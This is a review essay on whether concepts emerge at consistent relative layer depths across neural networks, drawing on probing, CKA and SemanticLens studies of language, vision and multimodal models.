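Most of the evidence about the order of concepts by depth comes from studies of a single architecture, such as Bau and colleagues' detectors in AlexNet and Konz and colleagues' probes in ResNet-18. The comparison of three object detectors can't test this order because nearly all its concepts were parts of faces or bodies.

A proper test needs several concepts, measured in the same way in at least two networks. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) provides one for two small language models, Gemma-2-2B with 26 layers and Llama-3.2-1B with 16. The researchers probed for four concepts, using 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative texts for each and holding out a fifth of them. For toxicity, they compared toxic sentences with cleaned-up versions of them. For sentiment, they compared favourable and unfavourable film reviews, and for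 truthfulness, true and false statements. The "reasoning" texts were questions that require combining several facts, and the contrasting texts were questions about a single fact.

They define a concept's depth as the layer where the average score of the positive texts along the concept's direction rises most in a single step, considering only layers where the probe's accuracy is close to its peak. The table adds relative depths, with the first layer as 0 and the last as 1.

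| Concept | Gemma-2-2B: layer | Relative depth | Accuracy | Llama-3.2-1B: layer | Relative depth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 14 | 0.56 | 88.2% | 1 | 0.07 | 55.2% |
| Reasoning | 15 | 0.60 | 87.6% | 9 | 0.60 | 76.5% |
| Sentiment | 21 | 0.84 | 80.1% | 15 | 1.00 | 63.0% |
| Toxicity | 22 | 0.88 | 90.0% | 14 | 0.93 | 90.9% |

The four concepts come in almost the same order in Llama as in Gemma, with only sentiment and toxicity swapped. But a random order would match Gemma's at least this closely one time in six, because 4 of the 24 possible orders agree with it on at least five of the six pairs of concepts. The value for truthfulness in Llama is also nearly meaningless, because the probe there is barely better than guessing. Without truthfulness, two of the three remaining pairs agree, and half of all possible orders do at least that well.

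The order also depends on how one defines depth. Toxicity comes last in Gemma in the table, but probes could detect it from early layers in both models, so ranking concepts by the layer where they first become detectable would put it near the beginning. Palit and colleagues replaced the main non-linear part of each layer with a sparse model, similar to a sparse autoencoder, and traced which of its features contribute to the toxicity probe's score. Two features from the first layer accounted for most of the signal. One responds to insults about a person's mental capacity and the other to swear words and slurs.

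Palit and colleagues prefer the steepest rise because a transformer layer adds its result to what it receives, so a late layer can pass on information that an early one computed. However, the steepest rise can occur late for reasons unrelated to the concept. The score is the dot product of the activation and the concept's direction, so it also grows with the activation's length, which usually increases with depth in transformers. Dividing each activation by its length before measuring the rise would remove this effect.

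In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) tested the order for much more similar concepts. They took pairs of words from WordNet, a database of relations between English words, and put them into sentences such as "Consider A and B together". A linear probe then classified each pair as unrelated or as an example of synonymy (happy and joyful), antonymy (happy and sad), hypernymy (from "dog" to the more general "animal") or hyponymy (from "dog" to the more specific "beagle"). The models were Pythia-70M (6 layers), GPT-2 (12 layers) and Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers). The table gives the accuracy on held-out pairs, both averaged over all layers and in the best layer. Guessing would give about 0.20.

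| Relation | Pythia-70M: average, best | GPT-2: average, best | Llama 3.1 8B: average, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonymy | 0.46, 0.49 | 0.50, 0.54 | 0.72, 0.74 |
| Antonymy | 0.65, 0.68 | 0.68, 0.73 | 0.91, 0.98 |
| Hypernymy | 0.50, 0.54 | 0.52, 0.56 | 0.66, 0.75 |
| Hyponymy | 0.55, 0.58 | 0.59, 0.64 | 0.80, 0.84 |

The peak layers came in no consistent order across the three models, but the profiles are too flat for this to count as evidence against the weakest depth claim. In Pythia, the best layer beats the average by 0.03 or 0.04, and the 95% confidence intervals extend 0.03 to either side, so the peak could move to another layer by chance.

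How easily each relation can be read varies less across models than the layer where it peaks. Antonymy is the easiest in every model, followed by hyponymy. Diera and Scherp report that synonymy is always the hardest, but in Llama hypernymy has a lower average than synonymy (0.66 compared with 0.72).

### How close the depths are

Diera and Scherp also calculated each profile's accuracy-weighted centre, scaled so that the last layer counts as 1. It was near 0.5 for every relation in every model. Their formula would give about 0.5 for almost any profile like these, so the result doesn't support their conclusion that the evidence concentrates in the middle layers. Suppose accuracy in a 32-layer model rises steadily from 0.60 in the first layer to 0.80 in the last. The peak is at 1.00, but the centre is at 0.53. If accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.60 instead, the centre is at 0.47. The formula doesn't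 subtract the accuracy of guessing, but doing so would move the first centre only to 0.54. The agreement between the three models is therefore no evidence that semantic relations have a characteristic depth.

When Diera and Scherp tested Llama's probes on "A occurs with B", a template absent from the training data, the average accuracy across layers fell from 0.72 to 0.47, but the best layers still reached 0.92. Probe accuracy apparently varies much more between layers on new wording than on familiar templates. This suggests measuring the profile on new wording, which would give it a clearer peak to compare between models.

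*Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) found a more informative agreement among seven language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Harada and Hamada gave each model the 60 statements of a personality questionnaire and asked which of the "Big Five" traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality and open-mindedness) each statement belongs to. They trained a probe on the last token's activation in each layer. In all seven models, the probe's accuracy rose steeply to a high level at a relative depth of around 0.2 and stayed high until the last layer.

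The profile starts steeply, so its onset is meaningful even though its peak is not. But the result is also close to what we would see if a concept took the same number of layers to compute in every model. Six of the seven models have between 28 and 36 layers, so a concept that took six layers would appear at a relative depth of 0.17 to 0.21 in all of them. In the seventh, Gemma 2B, which has 18 layers, it would appear at 0.33. Harada and Hamada describe the profiles of smaller and larger models in the same family as highly similar, which favours relative depth, but this evidence depends on one short network.

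The probes may also be able to classify statements from little more than their vocabulary. Harada and Hamada tested each statement with a probe trained on the other 59. The questionnaire has 15 narrower facets with four statements each, so the training set always included the other three statements about the same facet. With 60 statements, an accuracy of 80% would also have a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

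Different measurements give different depths, even for the same traits in the same network. In Llama 3 8B, the individual neurons that responded most selectively to one trait were concentrated in layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19 of 32, well after the traits had become readable. Harada and Hamada also cite studies by Cintas and colleagues and by Ju and colleagues in which the personality a model expresses in its answers became separable only in middle or late layers. They suggest that recognising a trait in a sentence takes fewer layers than preparing an answer that shows it. Anyone comparing depths therefore has to specify whether "extraversion" means a property of the text the model reads or of the text it is about to write.

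The other evidence on closeness is mixed. In Palit and colleagues' two models, the depths differ by 0.00 for reasoning, 0.05 for toxicity and 0.16 for sentiment, an average of 0.07 without truthfulness. Two depths picked at random between 0.55 and 1.00 would differ by 0.15 on average, so the models agree slightly better than chance, but on only three concepts. The face and body concepts in the object detectors all lie in or near the last fifth of the backbone, once the layers are counted consistently. All these depths refer to linear readability, which may appear later than the layer where a network first encodes a concept, as the early non-linear detection in Gemma-2-2B suggests.

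### Matching layers without testing concepts

Early comparisons of convolutional networks with transformers gave evidence against the strongest claim. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), Raghu and colleagues used CKA, which compares tables of similarities between pictures, to compare every layer of a ResNet with every layer of a vision transformer. Roughly the lower half of the ResNet resembled the lowest quarter of the transformer, and the upper half resembled roughly the next third. The transformer's last layers had no close counterpart in the ResNet.

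The middle of the ResNet best matches the transformer at a relative depth of about 0.25, and the end of the ResNet would match it at about 0.58. Pairing layers by relative depth would therefore misalign these networks, even though the matching layers come in the same order. A plausible reason is that attention lets a transformer combine distant parts of a picture in its first layer, while a convolutional network needs many layers before one position depends on the whole picture. CKA compares whole layers, so the result doesn't show how far any particular concept moves. But it suggests that the detector comparison was a favourable case, because all three of its networks were convolutional.

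Even within one architecture family, very large networks can have layers that don't match those of other networks. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2021), trained ResNets of many widths and depths. Networks that were very large for the amount of training data developed a block of consecutive layers with nearly identical representations according to CKA. The block differed between networks, even between networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. Outside the block, layers were often similar across widths and depths.

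If a block covers the layers from 0.4 to 0.8, the layer at relative depth 0.6 isn't distinctive within its own network, and it may not match the layer at 0.6 in another copy. The problem may be smaller for individual concepts. Nguyen and colleagues traced the block to the direction along which the activations vary most, and CKA gives that direction the most weight, so concepts encoded along directions with less variance could still develop normally inside the block. Accuracy profiles for several concepts would show whether they do.

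SemanticLens, a method that Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) present in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, can compare layers by the concepts in them. For each neuron, it collects the image patches that activate the neuron most, encodes them with a model such as CLIP and averages the results. Neurons from any layer of any network then have vectors in the same space. The similarity of layer M to layer N is

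S(M → N) = average over the neurons in M of the highest cosine similarity to any neuron in N

Suppose M has neurons for fur and wheels, and N has neurons for fur, wheels, grass and lettering. If matching neurons have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs 0.2, S(M → N) is 1, because every neuron in M has a match in N. In the other direction, S(N → M) is (1 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.2)/4, or 0.6. The difference shows that N has concepts that M lacks, which a symmetric measure such as CKA would hide. One limit of the method, which Dreyer and colleagues note, is that concepts with similar meanings, such as a zebra's stripes and a striped fish's, may play different roles in a network.

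A comparison of two ResNet50 networks using SemanticLens, one trained more extensively than the other, showed that both had concepts for birds. For the Komondor, a dog whose white coat looks like a mop, the less trained network used a mop-like concept that also helped it to recognise mops. The more extensively trained network had a concept specific to the breed, as well as more specific concepts for the fur of other dogs. Both networks have the same layers, so layers at the same relative depth can hold different concepts merely because one network had more training. A deeper network might likewise use its extra layers to build more high-level concepts. Its last layer would then hold a different mix of concepts from a shallower network's last layer, although both have a relative depth of 1.

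For language models, *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* offers better support for matching by relative depth. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested text representations from every layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, and of two models trained to produce text embeddings, on MTEB, a collection of benchmarks for tasks such as classifying texts and finding relevant documents. On classification, pairwise classification, retrieval and sentence similarity, performance rose at first, weakened or stalled at a relative depth of about 0.4 to 0.6 across the model families, and recovered near the end. The best results usually came from one of the last few layers, though not always the very last.

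Rizwan and colleagues also tested whether a layer places sentences with the same meaning close together. Each test has an original sentence, a paraphrase in other words and a distractor that shares most of the original's words but means something else. For "a black cat on a white chair", the distractor could be "a white cat on a black chair". A layer passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. When they averaged the vectors of all tokens, performance again often dipped in the middle layers. When they used only the last token's vector, it stagnated or rose slowly. A linear probe for the identity of each input token was also least accurate around the middle, so these layers represent both wording and meaning poorly.

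A valley at the same place in several models is good evidence that their processing goes through similar stages at similar relative depths, but weaker evidence that individual layers match. A layer before the valley's lowest point can perform as well as one after it, although the two may encode different things. The valley didn't appear in every task. Reranking performance was nearly constant across layers, and clustering performance generally improved with depth.

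### Words and pictures that match in the first layer

Gemma 3 4B accepts text and images. A separately trained vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, which enter the language model alongside the word vectors. Earlier studies had found that representations of the two kinds of input become similar only in the middle or late layers of such models. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) challenges this finding with a method that makes a picture from a word's activation.

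1. Record the activation of a word such as "Jupiter" in one layer of the language model, and subtract the average activation of 100 other words.
2. Start from a grey image and adjust it step by step until its activation in the same layer points in the same direction as the word's.
3. Show the finished image to GPT-5, which played no part in making it, and ask what it depicts.

If GPT-5 recognises Jupiter, the word's activation must have contained information about how Jupiter looks, in a form that matches how the language model represents pictures. The test covered more than 100 concepts at seven of the language model's 34 layers. At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than 50% of the images for animals, 70% for seasons, 50% for activities and 30% for celebrations. It recognised almost none of the images for famous people or nationalities at any layer.

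GPT-5 was told the category for these rates, so a guess among the four seasons would be right 25% of the time. Without being told the category, it reliably recognised only animals. The result for animals is convincing because there are far more animals to choose from. Some of the other images contained the written word instead of a picture of the thing, and Wybitul and colleagues didn't count how many. A failure doesn't show that word and picture are unaligned, since the search for an image may have gone wrong.

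In layers 15 and 20, recognition collapsed in almost every category, and it recovered only partly in layers 25 and 30. The results were similar with real photographs. In early and late layers, the activation of "apple" was more similar to photographs of apples than to photographs of oranges, but in the middle layers the activations of both words were more similar to random noise than to any photograph. The collapse occurs at a relative depth of about 0.44 to 0.59, which is inside the range where Rizwan and colleagues found their valley, and Gemma 3 is one of the families they tested. InternVL 3 8B showed no collapse for animals, so the collapse isn't a general feature of such models.

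A season is an abstract concept, but finding it in layer 1 for a picture doesn't contradict the idea that simple features come early and abstract concepts late, because layer 1 isn't early for a picture. Gemma 3's vision encoder has 27 layers, so the first layer of the language model is the 28th of 61 that process the picture, a relative depth of 0.46. For a word, the same layer is the first of 34, a relative depth of 0.03.

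The word "winter" is readable early because a language model starts by looking up a learned vector for each token, and that vector already reflects how people use the word. A photograph of winter starts as pixels, so the network has to work out the season from snow and bare trees. This also explains why single swear words reveal toxicity in the first layer, and why word choice alone was nearly enough to detect ambition. How late a concept becomes readable depends on how much of it the network still has to compute from the input. The depth of "winter" can therefore be stable across photographs and across single words, but differ between the two.

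### What else could produce the agreement

Where depths do agree, three other explanations compete with the idea that each concept has its own characteristic depth.

Flat profiles can produce agreement by arithmetic alone, as the centres near 0.5 show. If this is the cause, the centres should agree just as well for meaningless labels, and the peaks should move to other layers when researchers redraw the test examples. Neither should happen if the agreement comes from the networks. Flatness is enough to explain the results for the semantic relations, but it can't explain the steep rise for the Big Five traits, or why the detectors' probes for body parts became less accurate beyond SSD's backbone.

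If abstraction generally rises with depth because each layer builds on the last, any two networks would detect colours before animals. Concepts at the same level of abstraction would have no consistent order, so legs should come before heads in about half of all networks. If legs came first in nearly all of them, with clear peaks and enough test pictures, that would be evidence for characteristic depths. The swap of toxicity and sentiment between Gemma and Llama fits the general explanation if the two concepts are similarly abstract, although one swap is weak evidence. The valley in language models counts against the simplest form of this explanation, in which representations of meaning improve steadily from layer to layer.

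The third rival explanation is that the networks agree because they learned from similar data for a similar task. All three detectors learned from COCO, and language models learn to predict the next token on large, overlapping collections of text. If this explanation is right, the same concepts should appear at different depths when the same architecture is trained on other data or for another task. For example, snakes were easiest to read at the end of Konz and colleagues' ResNet-18, which was trained to name them. In a ResNet-18 trained only to recognise buildings, snakes should be easiest to read at an earlier layer or never become clearly readable.

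Rizwan and colleagues' results partly fit this prediction. Models further trained to follow instructions had almost the same profile as the original models in the first half of the network and did better in the second half. In the two embedding models, performance on the semantic tasks stayed level or rose slowly in the middle layers, then increased sharply. The training objective therefore seems to affect the later layers most. The agreement in the first half is weak evidence that the depth of concepts in early layers is independent of training, because an instruction-tuned model starts from the original model's weights and may have kept them.

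Researchers could test the explanations by training two architectures on two unrelated datasets, with several random starting weights for each combination. They would need to compare concepts at the same level of abstraction and use untrained copies of the networks as a baseline. If legs and heads kept distinct relative depths across all the combinations but not in the untrained copies, none of the three alternative explanations could account for the result.

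The language models in these studies are also a narrow sample. Apart from one embedding model with 12 billion parameters, the largest have about 8 billion, and all have openly available weights, which researchers need to read the activations layer by layer. The developers of the strongest models rarely allow this. Results from small models may not carry over to much larger ones, since the ResNets that Nguyen and colleagues trained developed their blocks of near-identical layers only when they were large relative to their training data.
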